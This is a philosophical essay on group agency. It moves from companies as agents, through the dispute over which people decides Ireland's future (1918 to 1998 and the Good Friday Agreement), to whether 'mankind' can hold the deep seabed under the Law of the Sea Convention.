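A company can exist in law without being able to act. Suppose its only two shareholders are also its only directors, and both die in a car crash. The company still owns its van and owes money to the bank, but nobody can revise its commitments or decide anything else on its behalf until the executors or a court arrange for new directors.

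In a takeover, the buyer acquires the company's shares, and the company continues to exist even if every director leaves. In a full merger, one company absorbs another, which then ceases to exist, but its contracts and debts usually pass to the company that absorbed it. Winding up a company is slower. A liquidator takes over from the directors, sells what the company owns and pays its creditors as far as the money allows. By the time the company is removed from the register, its only remaining purpose is to settle its affairs.

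A group can also stop being an agent without being formally dissolved. Pettit's trial votes work only if somebody gives way when the votes conflict. If nobody will, *Five elements of group agency* concludes that the members have failed as a group agent and may have to disband. Two shareholders who each own half a company and block all of each other's proposals are in much the same position, even if the company stays registered for years.

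### Whether "the company wants" is only shorthand

Some philosophers think that statements about what a group believes or intends are a convenient way of talking about individuals. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton defended this "summative" view in the 1970s. He argued that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are. This is plausible for the working class, which has no procedure for making decisions, but not for the worker-owned firm, which intends to forgo the pay rise even though none of its members intends to.

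The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig has a more careful reductive account. On his view, "the court upheld the law" describes what certain individuals did in their roles as judges. "The court" refers to whoever held those roles at the time, so the phrase can apply to different people in different years without referring to an agent beyond those individuals. A spokesperson's announcement counts as the group's because people have accepted an arrangement under which it does. Ludwig can describe the worker-owned firm the same way. Three people accepted a rule for turning votes into decisions, and the rule produced a decision that none of them would have made alone.

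Pettit accepts much of this, agreeing that if we copied all the facts about the members, including their readiness to follow the procedure, we would also have copied the group's judgements. But he denies that this makes the group's agency unreal. A company forms aims, makes judgements based on evidence and acts on them, and he sees nothing more that it would need to be an agent. It needs no special mental ingredient, he argues, because the biological material of a brain is not inherently mental either. In *Group Agents are not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit again rejects the idea that group agents are only a manner of speaking.

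Ludwig and Pettit disagree about whether a complete list of the world's agents would include a firm as well as the people in it. The dispute matters less than talk of group minds suggests, because both would read the same minutes to find out what the firm had decided, and both would expect its managers to act on them.

In a recent, psychological version of the objection, *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts the theory of group agency with Michael Tomasello's comparisons of young children and chimpanzees. On Tomasello's account, chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together each try to catch the prey for themselves, and afterwards each grabs as much as it can. Human partners form a joint goal and know what each of them has to do. As human groups grew, conventions everyone knew let strangers coordinate too. Spiegel concludes that individuals synchronise their intentions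 and that science does not need any further entity.

Most of this evidence concerns people like those on the beach, who Pettit already agrees can act together without being a group agent. The later conventions are closer to his subject because they help explain how people can follow a procedure at all. But they don't show how to describe a body whose procedure leads to a decision its members reject.

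Spiegel also responds to List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that we can often explain what a group does more simply by treating it as a single agent. She replies that this convenience does not prove that group agents exist. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler to use than a description of every particle in a gas, but physicists can reduce them to the statistics of those particles. This comparison helps her case less than it seems to, because physicists who explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules do not conclude that the gas has no temperature.

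Her objection to using the impossibility theorem is stronger. When the members' votes do not yield a consistent result, we could say that they have failed to form a group view, or relax one of the theorem's conditions. Neither response requires a group mind. She is right that the theorem alone does not show that group agents exist. It shows what a group would have to do to keep its answers consistent, but we have to study actual courts and companies to learn whether they do it.

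The most practical disagreement is about whom to blame. In 2019 American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over its handling of users' privacy, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data on some 87 million of them. List and Pettit think we should hold such a company responsible in addition to any guilty individuals, because this gives its members a reason to change how it makes decisions. Spiegel answers that a penalty always falls on people in the end, perhaps on an employee who knew nothing and loses her job. She would prefer companies to have transparent structures that make particular people answerable.

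This is a good argument about whom to punish, but it doesn't show that a company's policy is just the misconduct of its current managers. If a court removed every guilty manager but left the policy and the bonuses in place, their successors might well do the same.

### A will that none of the members has

Pettit calls group agents persons, though of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no feelings or perceptions, and they form views only on matters that bear on their purposes. He also holds that when a member's wishes conflict with the group's, the member has the final say on whether to act on the group's behalf.

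If A, B and C all leave their party over the winter and three newcomers who favour higher taxes replace them, no member will agree with the pledge of the previous March. The party will still oppose raising taxes until the newcomers vote to drop the pledge, and a treasurer who drafts its budget will have to respect that.

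## Which people's will counted in Ireland, 1918 to 1998

For most of the twentieth century, people in Ireland broadly agreed that "the people" should decide who governed the island, but they disagreed about which people that was. Thousands died in the conflicts that followed. A nation that wants to govern itself starts without any equivalent of a company's articles, which set out who may vote and which a court can consult if somebody disputes the result.

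### What makes a people

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau responds to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's claim that a people can give itself to a king. If it can, Rousseau says, it must have been a people before it made the gift, so we should first examine the act that made it one. He argues that everyone must have agreed to that act, because a majority can decide for everyone only if all have already agreed to go by majorities. Without that agreement, a hundred people who want a master have no right to vote on behalf of ten who don't.

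After that, a people can have a general will, which Rousseau distinguishes from the will of all. The will of all is the sum of what people want for themselves. The general will concerns only their common interest, and he describes it as what remains when the pluses and minuses among private wishes cancel out. Suppose a village is deciding whether to build a flood wall. Each household would like the others to pay, and those wishes cancel because they can't all come true. The wish to stay dry remains because every household shares it.

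Rousseau regards a vote as a way of finding out what the general will is, so he thinks citizens in the minority were mistaken about it. This may be a fair reply to a villager who opposed the wall that now protects his house, but it doesn't answer someone who voted no because he doesn't accept that he belongs to the village. Rousseau calls people who reject the founding agreement foreigners among citizens, but once a state exists, he takes living there as consent. Unionists, who wanted Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted it to govern itself, both lived in Ireland, and neither group thought that living there committed them to the other side's state.

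The American political scientist William Riker later criticized the idea of a general will because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such a cycle needs at least three options, but the difficulty in Ireland arises even with two.

The French historian Ernest Renan, in *What is a Nation?* (1882), relied on continuing consent, whereas Rousseau had relied on a founding act. Germany had annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine eleven years earlier, and defenders of the annexation pointed to the inhabitants' language and descent. Renan denied that race, language, religion, rivers or mountains make a nation. He thought a nation consists of shared memories and a present wish to go on living together, and he called its existence a daily plebiscite. He advised asking the inhabitants when a border was in dispute. This advice was useful for Alsace, because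 everybody knew which territory Germany had taken, but in Ireland people disagreed about which inhabitants to ask.

Rousseau and Renan would both have accepted the sceptic's premise that groups dissolve, but neither thought that a people had to be permanent to have a will. Rousseau held that the body politic, like the human body, begins to die at birth, and that no state can hope to last forever if even Sparta and Rome perished. Renan said that nations had begun and would end, and he expected a European confederation to replace them.

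### A vote cannot choose its own voters

The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that the people cannot decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, following a 1983 paper by Frederick Whelan. Arrhenius notes in *Democratic boundary problem* that very little had been written about it before Whelan and Robert Dahl. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) uses the question of which constituency should have approved a treaty in Northern Ireland to show that the problem is practical.

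Suppose an island with a hundred voters is considering a change of government.

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| North | 10 | 20 | No |
| Whole island | 70 | 30 | Yes |

The counts are correct, and everyone accepts majority rule. The islanders might hold another vote on whether the north should decide for itself. If everyone votes for the arrangement that gives the result they want, the whole island will reject a separate decision by 70 to 30, while the north will demand one by 20 to 10. The same dispute can arise within the north. Suppose ten of its voters live near the border and favour the change by seven to three. If the north may decide without the south, these border voters can ask why they may not decide without the rest of the north.

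In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that a vote should include everyone whose interests are at stake. But who is affected depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. If a town considers building a reservoir that would flood a farm outside its boundary, the farmer loses his land only if the town votes yes. The town must decide who can vote before it knows the result, so to include him it must include everyone the decision might affect. Since voters could put almost anything on the agenda, Goodin concluded that, in principle, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. He knew this was impractical, and suggested that smaller electorates could instead accept limits on what they do to outsiders, or compensate them.

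Critics object that a principle for drawing boundaries is of little help if it removes them all. Having an interest in a decision also doesn't always give someone a right to make it. A café owner may lose most of his customers if the company across the road moves, but few people would give him a seat on its board. In the Irish case, the principle would include taxpayers in Britain, who help pay for Northern Ireland's public services and far outnumber the island's population.

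Another proposal is to include everyone subject to a state's laws. In 1918 that would have meant the whole United Kingdom, because Parliament in London made Ireland's laws. Irish nationalists disputed that arrangement, so a rule based on it couldn't have persuaded them.

### Four ways to count the election of 1918

The invented island resembles Ireland at the general election of December 1918. Sinn Féin promised that its members would stay away from Westminster and set up an Irish republic. The older Irish Party wanted self-government within the United Kingdom, and unionists wanted to keep the union.

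Sinn Féin won 73 of the United Kingdom's 707 seats, a small minority. *Khaki Election 1918*, published by 1914-1918-online, puts turnout at a low 57.2 per cent. The result looks very different within Ireland, and different again in the north. The percentages below combine the candidates on each side, using constituency results that Nicholas Whyte compiled for ARK, a Northern Irish research archive.

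| Area | Nationalist vote | Unionist vote | Seats (nationalist–unionist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 69% | 29% | 79–26 |
| Ulster, nine counties | 39% | 58% | 15–23 |
| The six counties that became Northern Ireland | 31% | 66% | 7–23 |
| Fermanagh and Tyrone, two of the six | 54% | 46% | 3–2 |

Sinn Féin's 46.9 per cent of the vote across the whole island probably understates its support, because it won 25 seats without a contest and nobody voted there. If voters in those seats had behaved like voters in the contested seats that Sinn Féin won, it would have had about 52 per cent. (ARK's own estimate is 53, but its party totals add up to more votes than the calculation uses.) The 52 per cent estimate is itself probably low, because parties tend not to contest seats where they expect to lose heavily. In the north, Sinn Féin and the Irish Party also agreed not to compete with each other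 in some seats, so their separate totals there are a poor guide to support for a republic.

The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin landslide in 1918 not quite what it seemed* argues that the Ulster results disprove any uniform Irish desire for self-determination. They do, but nationalists needed only a majority, counted across the whole island. An ordinary general election could not establish that the island was the right unit for counting, however people voted.

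### Partition

In January 1919 Sinn Féin's elected members met in Dublin as the first Dáil, or Irish parliament, and declared independence for the whole island. Parliament in London responded with the Government of Ireland Act 1920, which provided for two parliaments in Ireland, one for six northern counties and one for the other twenty-six. Unionist leaders preferred the six counties to the nine of historic Ulster because unionists would have a safer majority there, and no referendum was held on the choice. At the first election to the northern parliament, in May 1921, unionists won 40 of the 52 seats.

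Fermanagh and Tyrone became part of Northern Ireland along with the other four counties, although both had voted nationalist in 1918. Unionists who argued that a majority elsewhere could not force Ulster out of the United Kingdom had difficulty justifying why Tyrone should be forced to stay. The Anglo-Irish Treaty of 1921, which made the south self-governing as the Irish Free State, appeared to offer a remedy by providing for a commission to redraw the border according to the inhabitants' wishes, as far as economic and geographic conditions allowed.

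This was close to Renan's advice. But the treaty didn't specify whether the commission should find out the inhabitants' wishes by county, by parish or along the whole border, and the commission never held a vote. In 1925 the governments in London, Dublin and Belfast agreed to leave the border where it was.

### The poll that nationalists boycotted

From 1949, British law guaranteed that Northern Ireland would not leave the United Kingdom without the consent of its own parliament. London suspended that parliament in 1972, during the violence known as the Troubles, and on 8 March 1973 it asked Northern Ireland's voters instead whether to stay in the United Kingdom. They chose to stay by 591,820 votes to 6,463, almost 99 per cent of the vote.

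Nationalists had boycotted the poll, so the 99 per cent doesn't measure how united Northern Ireland was. The Irish Times' *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?* (2026) recounts that people burned ballots on bonfires and raided polling stations, and that a British soldier was killed. But the electorate was a little over a million, so more than half of everyone entitled to vote had chosen the union. Full participation would have made the result closer without reversing it.

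Nationalists could see beforehand that they would lose, and taking part would have made the defeat worse for them, because voting would have implied that Northern Ireland was entitled to decide by itself. In Rousseau's terms, the government was asking for a majority decision from people who had never unanimously agreed to accept majority rule among themselves.

The *Northern Ireland Constitution Act 1973* (1973) barred another poll for at least ten years. No British government has held one since.

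### What the Good Friday Agreement did about it

On 10 April 1998 the British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's parties concluded the Good Friday Agreement, also known as the Belfast Agreement. The constitutional section of *The Agreement* (1998) recognises two peoples at once. The right to bring about a united Ireland belongs to "the people of the island of Ireland alone", as nationalists had always held. But they can exercise it only "by agreement between the two parts", north and south, and with the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland, as unionists had always insisted.

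The same section states that a majority on the island wants unity and a majority in Northern Ireland wants to keep the union, and it treats both wishes as legitimate. A nationalist in Derry is therefore in the majority on the island but in the minority in Northern Ireland. Both governments also promised to legislate for unity if north and south chose it, and they made these promises binding on each other in a treaty (Irish Treaty Series, 2000).

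On the island of a hundred voters, the consent rule would block the change, since the north opposes it by 20 to 10. If six northern opponents changed their minds, the north would favour it by 16 to 14, and it could go ahead without the agreement of the remaining fourteen. The drafters tried to make losing more bearable by requiring whichever state governs Northern Ireland to act with "rigorous impartiality" and by letting people there identify as Irish, British or both, and keep both citizenships whatever happened to the border.

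The Republic also had to change its constitution, which had claimed the whole island as national territory since 1937. Few laws attribute a will to a nation as directly as the new Article 3, which refers to "the firm will of the Irish nation" to unite the people of the island. But the article also makes unity conditional on the consent of a majority in each jurisdiction. Article 2 entitles everyone born on the island to belong to the nation, so a unionist in Belfast can decline to belong and still vote on unity.

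### Two referendums on one day

Voters on both sides of the border went to the polls on 22 May 1998.

| | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 676,966 (71.1%) | 274,979 (28.9%) | 81.1% |
| Republic of Ireland | 1,442,583 (94.4%) | 85,748 (5.6%) | 56.3% |

In both Northern Ireland and the Republic, more than half of all registered voters voted yes in 1998, so low turnout in the Republic doesn't undermine the result. The whole island also voted on its political future on the same day for the first time since 1918.

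The two electorates answered different questions, however. Voters in Northern Ireland said whether they supported the agreement, while voters in the Republic approved a constitutional amendment that allowed the state to join it. The combined yes vote for the island was 85 per cent, but that total had no legal effect, and the organisers had deliberately kept the counts apart. Northern Ireland had no official count by community, but surveys suggested that Catholics were almost unanimously in favour and that Protestants were much more evenly divided.

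### Who decides when to ask again

The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* put the consent rule into British law. Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of those voting in a poll there choose otherwise. If they choose a united Ireland, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a British minister, must present Parliament with proposals agreed by the British and Irish governments.

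Under Schedule 1 of the same act, the minister may order a poll at any time, and must do so if a majority for unity "appears likely", but must leave at least seven years between polls. The schedule doesn't specify what evidence would make a majority likely, and in 2020 Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal rejected an argument that the minister had to publish a policy on it. The agreement had settled the boundary problem for territories, but the schedule leaves it open for individuals. The order for each poll must specify who may vote, so a minister would have to decide whether to include sixteen-year-olds, for example, or people who had moved to Glasgow.

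The Irish Times' *How would a Border poll on Irish unity get called* (2026) lists opinion polls, election results and a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly among the signs a minister might consider. In October 2026 The Irish Times averaged the opinion polls of the previous three years and found 48 per cent for the United Kingdom, 35 per cent for a united Ireland and 17 per cent undecided. Leaving out the undecided puts unity at about 42 per cent. Yet IrishCentral's *Blowback for Burnham* reports a poll for the campaign group European Movement Ireland in which 63 per cent of respondents in Northern Ireland said they would vote for a united Ireland in the EU. The mention of the EU may have mattered, since Northern Ireland voted to stay in it in 2016 while the United Kingdom as a whole voted to leave. An average of many polls is better evidence than a single poll with a condition in its question,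 and on that evidence the duty to call a vote has not arisen.

Support for unity has risen by about 1.1 points a year over the past decade. At that rate it would pass 50 per cent in 2039, but support has fallen before, when the Irish economy collapsed after 2008. Some people would prefer to wait for a majority of 60 or 70 per cent, to avoid a very close result. Katy Hayward, a political sociologist at Queen's University Belfast, told The Irish Times that this would be unfair, because supporters of unity would need a supermajority while their opponents could keep the current arrangement with a minority. The statute supports her position, since it refers only to a majority of those voting.

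The dispute over which people decides continues. In August 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that a referendum was "off the table", arguing that the divisions such votes cause take a long time to heal (Bir, 2026, *UK premier says united Ireland poll ‘off the table’*). Michelle O'Neill, Northern Ireland's First Minister and vice-president of Sinn Féin, replied that Ireland's future was for "the people of this island alone". In November, The Irish Times' *Northern Secretary ‘does not detect’ conditions for a united Ireland poll* (2026) quoted the Secretary of State, Chris Bryant, as saying that it was for "the people of Northern Ireland" to decide. O'Neill and Bryant each drew on a different part of the same paragraphs. Burnham had a weaker case, because the law gives the decision to Bryant and obliges him to call a poll if a majority for unity appears likely, regardless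 of the prime minister's view of referendums.

### Whether the agreement found a will or made a procedure

The 1998 agreement can be seen as revealing a will that had been there all along. On this view, people on the island wanted peace more than they wanted to win, and large majorities said so once they were asked properly. The size of the vote is good evidence for this, and so is its spread. Majorities in both the north and the south backed the agreement, although the two had voted in opposite ways in 1918.

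But people voted yes to the Good Friday Agreement for incompatible reasons. Many nationalists saw it as a route to a united Ireland, while many unionists saw it as a guarantee against one. A majority in Northern Ireland supported the agreement, but no single account of its purpose had majority support there. Anyone who says the vote revealed one people's will should be able to say what that people wanted for the border, and the drafters themselves recorded two opposing wishes about it.

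The other reading is that the negotiators created a procedure that rival peoples could accept without first agreeing which of them was entitled to decide. This fits the text better and explains why the agreement could outlast some of the opposition to it. The Democratic Unionist Party, which campaigned for a no vote in 1998, went into government with Sinn Féin in 2007. Nobody in Northern Ireland now under 46 had a vote on the agreement, yet it still binds the British and Irish governments. States, like companies, can keep a commitment after the people who made it have gone, so the procedure doesn't depend on a single Irish people having existed in 1998 or existing now.

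The procedure favours unionists by giving a veto to a territory whose border their leaders had helped to choose because it contained a unionist majority. It also favours nationalists, because a minister can call another vote after seven years if voters reject unity, but neither the agreement nor the act provides for a vote on going back if they accept it. Each side accepted terms that it would not have written, which is a reason to call the result a bargain rather than the will of one people.

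The agreement still depended on what people wanted, since the governments could not have used the island-wide total to override a no vote in the north. But politicians had to decide beforehand to count the two electorates separately, and neither people had given them a mandate to choose that method. Voters approved it only afterwards, through the same counts whose authority was in question. The votes did not meet Rousseau's demand for one unanimous agreement at the start, since 274,979 people in Northern Ireland voted no. However, enough people on both sides of the border accepted the result, including many who had lost, that the next dispute was about when to hold a poll.

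## Mankind as holder of the deep seabed

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea concerns all of humanity, whereas even the largest electorate proposed in the Irish dispute was a small part of it. The Convention vests the minerals of the deep ocean floor in "mankind as a whole" and sets up an international body to act on mankind's behalf. If the sceptic is right that humanity is only the name of a biological species, the drafters vested these minerals in a classification, which cannot own property.

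### Whether a species is a classification

On the older view, a species is a class, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, and nothing else is. Naturalists likewise looked for traits that every human being has and no other animal could have. Darwin's theory of evolution made the search look hopeless, because the members of a species vary and the species itself changes. Whichever trait we choose, such as speech or walking on two legs, some people lack it.

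In 1974 the American biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is an individual, meaning a particular thing that exists in certain places over a certain period, as France does. On this view, people are parts of humanity as provinces are parts of France, and "humanity" is a proper name that no set of traits defines. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea in 1978. Suppose astronauts found creatures with our anatomy and our genes on a planet where life had begun separately. On Hull's view they would not be human, because they don't share our descent, though they would be if humanity were a class. For the same reason, a bird exactly like the dodo that evolved next century would be a new species, so extinction is permanent.

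Some philosophers still think of species as kinds, each with a loose cluster of traits that descent and interbreeding keep together. Even if Ghiselin and Hull are right that species are individuals, and the sceptic was wrong to call humanity a mere classification, an individual in their sense need not have aims. The Rhine is one, and it has a source, a history and tributaries that are parts of it, but no aims. *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago and will die out at some point, and nothing in that history requires the species to have aims either. Ghiselin compared the place of species in evolutionary theory to the place of firms in economics, but a species has nothing like a firm's board, which can vote to buy a rival.

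The species is also a poor match for the owner named in the Convention, because its parts include everyone who has ever lived, and the dead cannot benefit from nickel mined from the seabed. Lawyers who write about mankind's rights mean the living and perhaps those yet to be born.

### What people can do together without deciding anything

Some groups that are not agents may still be able to do things, and perhaps to have duties. In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. She imagined seven strangers in a subway carriage, one of whom strangles another over several minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more together almost certainly could have. Held thought the five were responsible as a collection, because any reasonable person could see what they needed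 to do. She thought that when the right course is less obvious, we cannot blame a random collection for failing to take it, but we may still blame it for failing to organise itself so that it could decide.

Eight billion people cannot coordinate by catching one another's eye and standing up, as passengers in a subway carriage can, and they disagree about what should happen to the seabed. Held's point about organising applies better to them, since somebody can always propose a meeting. But if a group has a duty to set up a way of deciding, that suggests it has not yet decided anything.

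In *Collectivities without Intention*, Elizabeth Cripps defines a collectivity as a set of individuals who depend on one another to achieve some purpose or satisfy some fundamental interest, whether or not they acknowledge it. People with blond hair are only an aggregate, but blind people in Britain may be a collectivity, because the public provision each of them needs will be made for all or for none. Another of her examples is people who own second homes around a village green and use them on different days. None of them knows whether the others use the green, but each wants it to be pleasant and any of them could spoil it.

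Cripps does not explicitly defend a collectivity of humanity, and her definition gives different results for different issues. Everyone depends on everyone else for a stable climate. It is harder to see how a farmer in Bolivia and a nurse in Oslo depend on each other for nickel from the Pacific, since mines on land also supply it. The case for mutual dependence would be stronger if seabed mining damaged life throughout the ocean. Even then, dependence would give people a common interest without settling what to do about it, just as the homeowners all want a pleasant green but may disagree about whether to allow football on it.

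The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group with a common interest can also have abilities, even if the group is not an agent. It can bring about an outcome if each member can do something that forms part of a pattern of behaviour across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. A mob can storm the United States Capitol, although no member could do it alone. Shoppers and dairies can bring about a standard price for milk without any of them thinking about it. Humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable.

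The word "robustly" excludes flukes. Collins denies that fifty philosophers at a conference are able to all hit the bull's-eye at darts tonight. Even if each of them hit it nine times out of ten, all fifty would succeed only about once in 200 attempts. But she thinks humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. It won't happen, but only because people have no reason to do it. She considers this view of ability politically useful because it stops people from claiming they can't act when they are merely unwilling.

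One difficulty is that Collins requires every member to be able to play a part, and humanity includes newborn babies. She allows that somebody with nothing to contribute can play a part by staying out of the way. But she also ties abilities to intentional behaviour, and a newborn doesn't stay out of the way intentionally. She could avoid this difficulty by requiring only that enough members be able to contribute.

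A harder problem is that people may each pick a part of a different pattern. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor will pass safely if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Each can play a part in a pattern that avoids a collision, so on Collins's definition they are able to avoid one, but they may still bump into each other. For eight billion people with thousands of possible plans, most of the difficulty is in settling on the same one. Collins gives good reason to think that people could manage the seabed well, but having this kind of ability doesn't give them a way to choose how.

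### Whether humanity can have obligations

Most philosophers who think such groups have abilities also think they have obligations. Bill Wringe argues that if everyone has a right to the means of subsistence, somebody must have a duty to provide those means. Since no individual could do so, he concludes that the duty falls on everyone in the world together. One objection is that the world's population is not an agent. Wringe replies that a duty can belong to one party and be addressed to another, and that this one belongs to the whole population but is addressed to individuals, who can act on it.

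The weak step is inferring from a right that somebody already has a duty. People who lack food may instead give everyone else a reason to create an institution that could take on the duty. Collins cites Holly Lawford-Smith as holding that a duty requires control over the outcome. Lawford-Smith doubts that there is any "we" in sentences such as "we must stop climate change". Sometimes such a sentence is shorthand for "each of us must". This works for giving blood, because every extra donor helps. It doesn't work for lifting a fallen tree that takes six people, because one person pulling alone achieves nothing. That person can look for five others, and Lawford-Smith thinks telling people to do so is more useful than assigning a duty to a group that cannot act.

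Collins reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument:

1. Groups that are not agents cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.
3. So groups that are not agents cannot have obligations.

To support the first premise, she considers ways such a group might seem to decide. Suppose every human being decides to help halt global warming. Each person controls only their own decision, and no rule turns the eight billion decisions into one. People who reach the same view by arguing on an internet forum have persuaded one another, but each still decides alone. Conditional promises don't produce a joint decision either. A driver may resolve to turn left if the car in front does, but the two drivers have not decided together.

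Collins supports the second premise by arguing that obligations are meant to guide action. We address demands only to things that can decide how to respond, so we don't give orders to volcanoes. If a voice from a giant loudspeaker told humanity to halt climate change, each listener would find the task far beyond what he or she could do.

Held's subway carriage is an awkward case for this argument, since the five passengers would know what to do if told "Stop him!" Collins accepts that people in very small groups may share an obligation, and limits her conclusion to large ones. But orders seem to fail when people cannot work out their own part, which can happen even in a group of six, so size may not be what matters. In her example about noses, Collins imagines aliens broadcasting an order to everyone on Earth, and even then each listener would know what to do.

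On this point the seabed is much more like the climate example than the noses example. Nobody could work out their own part from an instruction to use the ocean floor for everyone's benefit. For mankind to decide anything about it, somebody has to supply a procedure.

### What the Convention gives to mankind

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should be the common heritage of mankind. He feared that the few countries with the technology to reach it would otherwise divide it among themselves. Three years later the General Assembly adopted the principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994, made the principle treaty law.

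Article 137 forbids any state to claim sovereignty over this seabed, which the Convention calls the Area. It vests all rights in the Area's minerals in mankind as a whole, "on whose behalf the [International Seabed] Authority shall act". Article 140 requires that mining there benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries, and Article 153 gives the Authority control of it. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) puts the Area at about 54 per cent of the world's oceans.

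The main resource is a layer of potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the crew of HMS *Challenger* first found them in 1873, and they lie mostly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. The Authority has issued 31 mineral exploration contracts, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but has not yet allowed commercial mining.

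The Convention can give mankind rights without assuming that mankind has a will. Trustees can hold a house for a two-year-old's benefit and decide whether to rent it out, and nobody supposes that the child made the decision. A trust can even benefit grandchildren who have not been born. If the Authority is a trustee of this kind, the phrase "on behalf of" implies only that mankind should benefit from its decisions.

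A child can grow up and sue bad trustees, but mankind never reaches an age at which it can sue the Authority, its trustee. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said it was arguable that Article 137 entitles the Authority to claim compensation for damage to the Area, because the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Member states and mining contractors can bring cases against the Authority, but an ordinary person who thinks it is neglecting mankind's interests cannot.

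It is also unclear what benefiting mankind as a whole means in practice. If the Authority collected a billion dollars a year in royalties, an equal split among the world's people would give each person about 12 cents. An equal split among some 170 member states would give each state nearly $6 million, which is almost $500 for each inhabitant of Naoero, the Pacific island state long known as Nauru, and less than half a cent for each inhabitant of India. The Convention requires equitable sharing but contains no formula for it. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing among the questions that the Authority's members had not resolved by March 2026.

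### Thirty-six states and four chambers

Article 157 describes the Authority as the organisation through which the states that joined the Convention organise and control activities in the Area. Its members are 171 states and the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). All of them sit in the Assembly, where each state has one vote. Naoero has about 12,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so if these votes stood for people, one person in Naoero would count as much as about 120,000 in India.

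The Assembly tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. But a 1994 agreement, which states negotiated to meet the objections of developed countries, limits the Assembly's power. On any matter that also falls to the smaller Council, the Assembly can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.

The Council has 36 members, whom the Assembly elects from five groups:

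| Group | Seats | States it represents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Largest consumers or importers of the minerals |
| B | 4 | Largest investors in seabed mining |
| C | 4 | Largest exporters of the same minerals |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as landlocked ones |
| E | 18 | All regions, to balance the Council as a whole |

Groups A, B and C each form a chamber for voting, and the developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth. When consensus fails, most decisions of substance need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any one chamber can block them. If three of the four investors vote against a proposal, it fails even if the other 33 members support it.

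Approval of a mining project follows the opposite rule. If the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends approving a plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 Council members oppose.

Before any of this can happen in an orderly way, the Council has to adopt regulations for commercial mining, known as the Mining Code. The Convention requires the Council to adopt them by consensus, defined as the absence of any formal objection. A single member can therefore hold them up, which helps explain why they remain unfinished. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reported that in March 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, hoped to complete them by the end of the year. The Research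 Institute for Sustainability now expects negotiations to run into 2027.

Unequal votes do not prevent the Authority from being a group agent. Shareholders in a company also have unequal votes, and the Authority has the procedure, authorised spokesperson and ability to bind itself by contract that such an agent needs. But voting weights in the Council depend on money and minerals. A state qualifies for group B by investing in seabed mining, and nobody has argued that investors know better than other people what mankind wants. The chambers make more sense as a concession to persuade rich countries to join.

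### Who has no vote

The United States, Türkiye, Israel and Venezuela are among the states that have not joined the Authority. The 1994 agreement reserves a seat in group A for the United States if it ever does. Until then, the Authority acts on behalf of all mankind, including more than 300 million Americans who have no government to speak for them there.

People in member states are represented only by their governments. Frank Murphy of French Polynesia, who has worked to get Indigenous rights into the draft regulations, told Grist, "we have no vote". He recalled that the first time he and his colleagues added passages to the draft, all of them were removed. Many governments also stay away from the Assembly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted representatives of 85 members there in July 2026. If the count is right, attendance was slightly below the majority of members that the Convention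 requires for a quorum.

Future generations have no seat in the Assembly or the Council, and the Convention appoints nobody to speak for them. Their interests are represented indirectly, through the Authority's duty to protect the marine environment and through environmental groups that attend as observers. This gap is serious because the nodules take millions of years to form, so anyone born after a field has been mined will find it bare. A guardian for future people could defend their interests by arguing for saving part of the revenue or leaving some fields unmined. But the guardian could not report what they want, because people who do not yet exist have no wishes about cobalt, and what they come to want may depend on whether their grandparents mined it.

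### Mining without the Authority

In March 2025, near the end of a Council meeting, delegates in Kingston learned that a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company planned to ask the United States for permission to mine the Area. Carvalho replied that mining without the Authority's approval would break international law. The following month, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining in both American and international waters.

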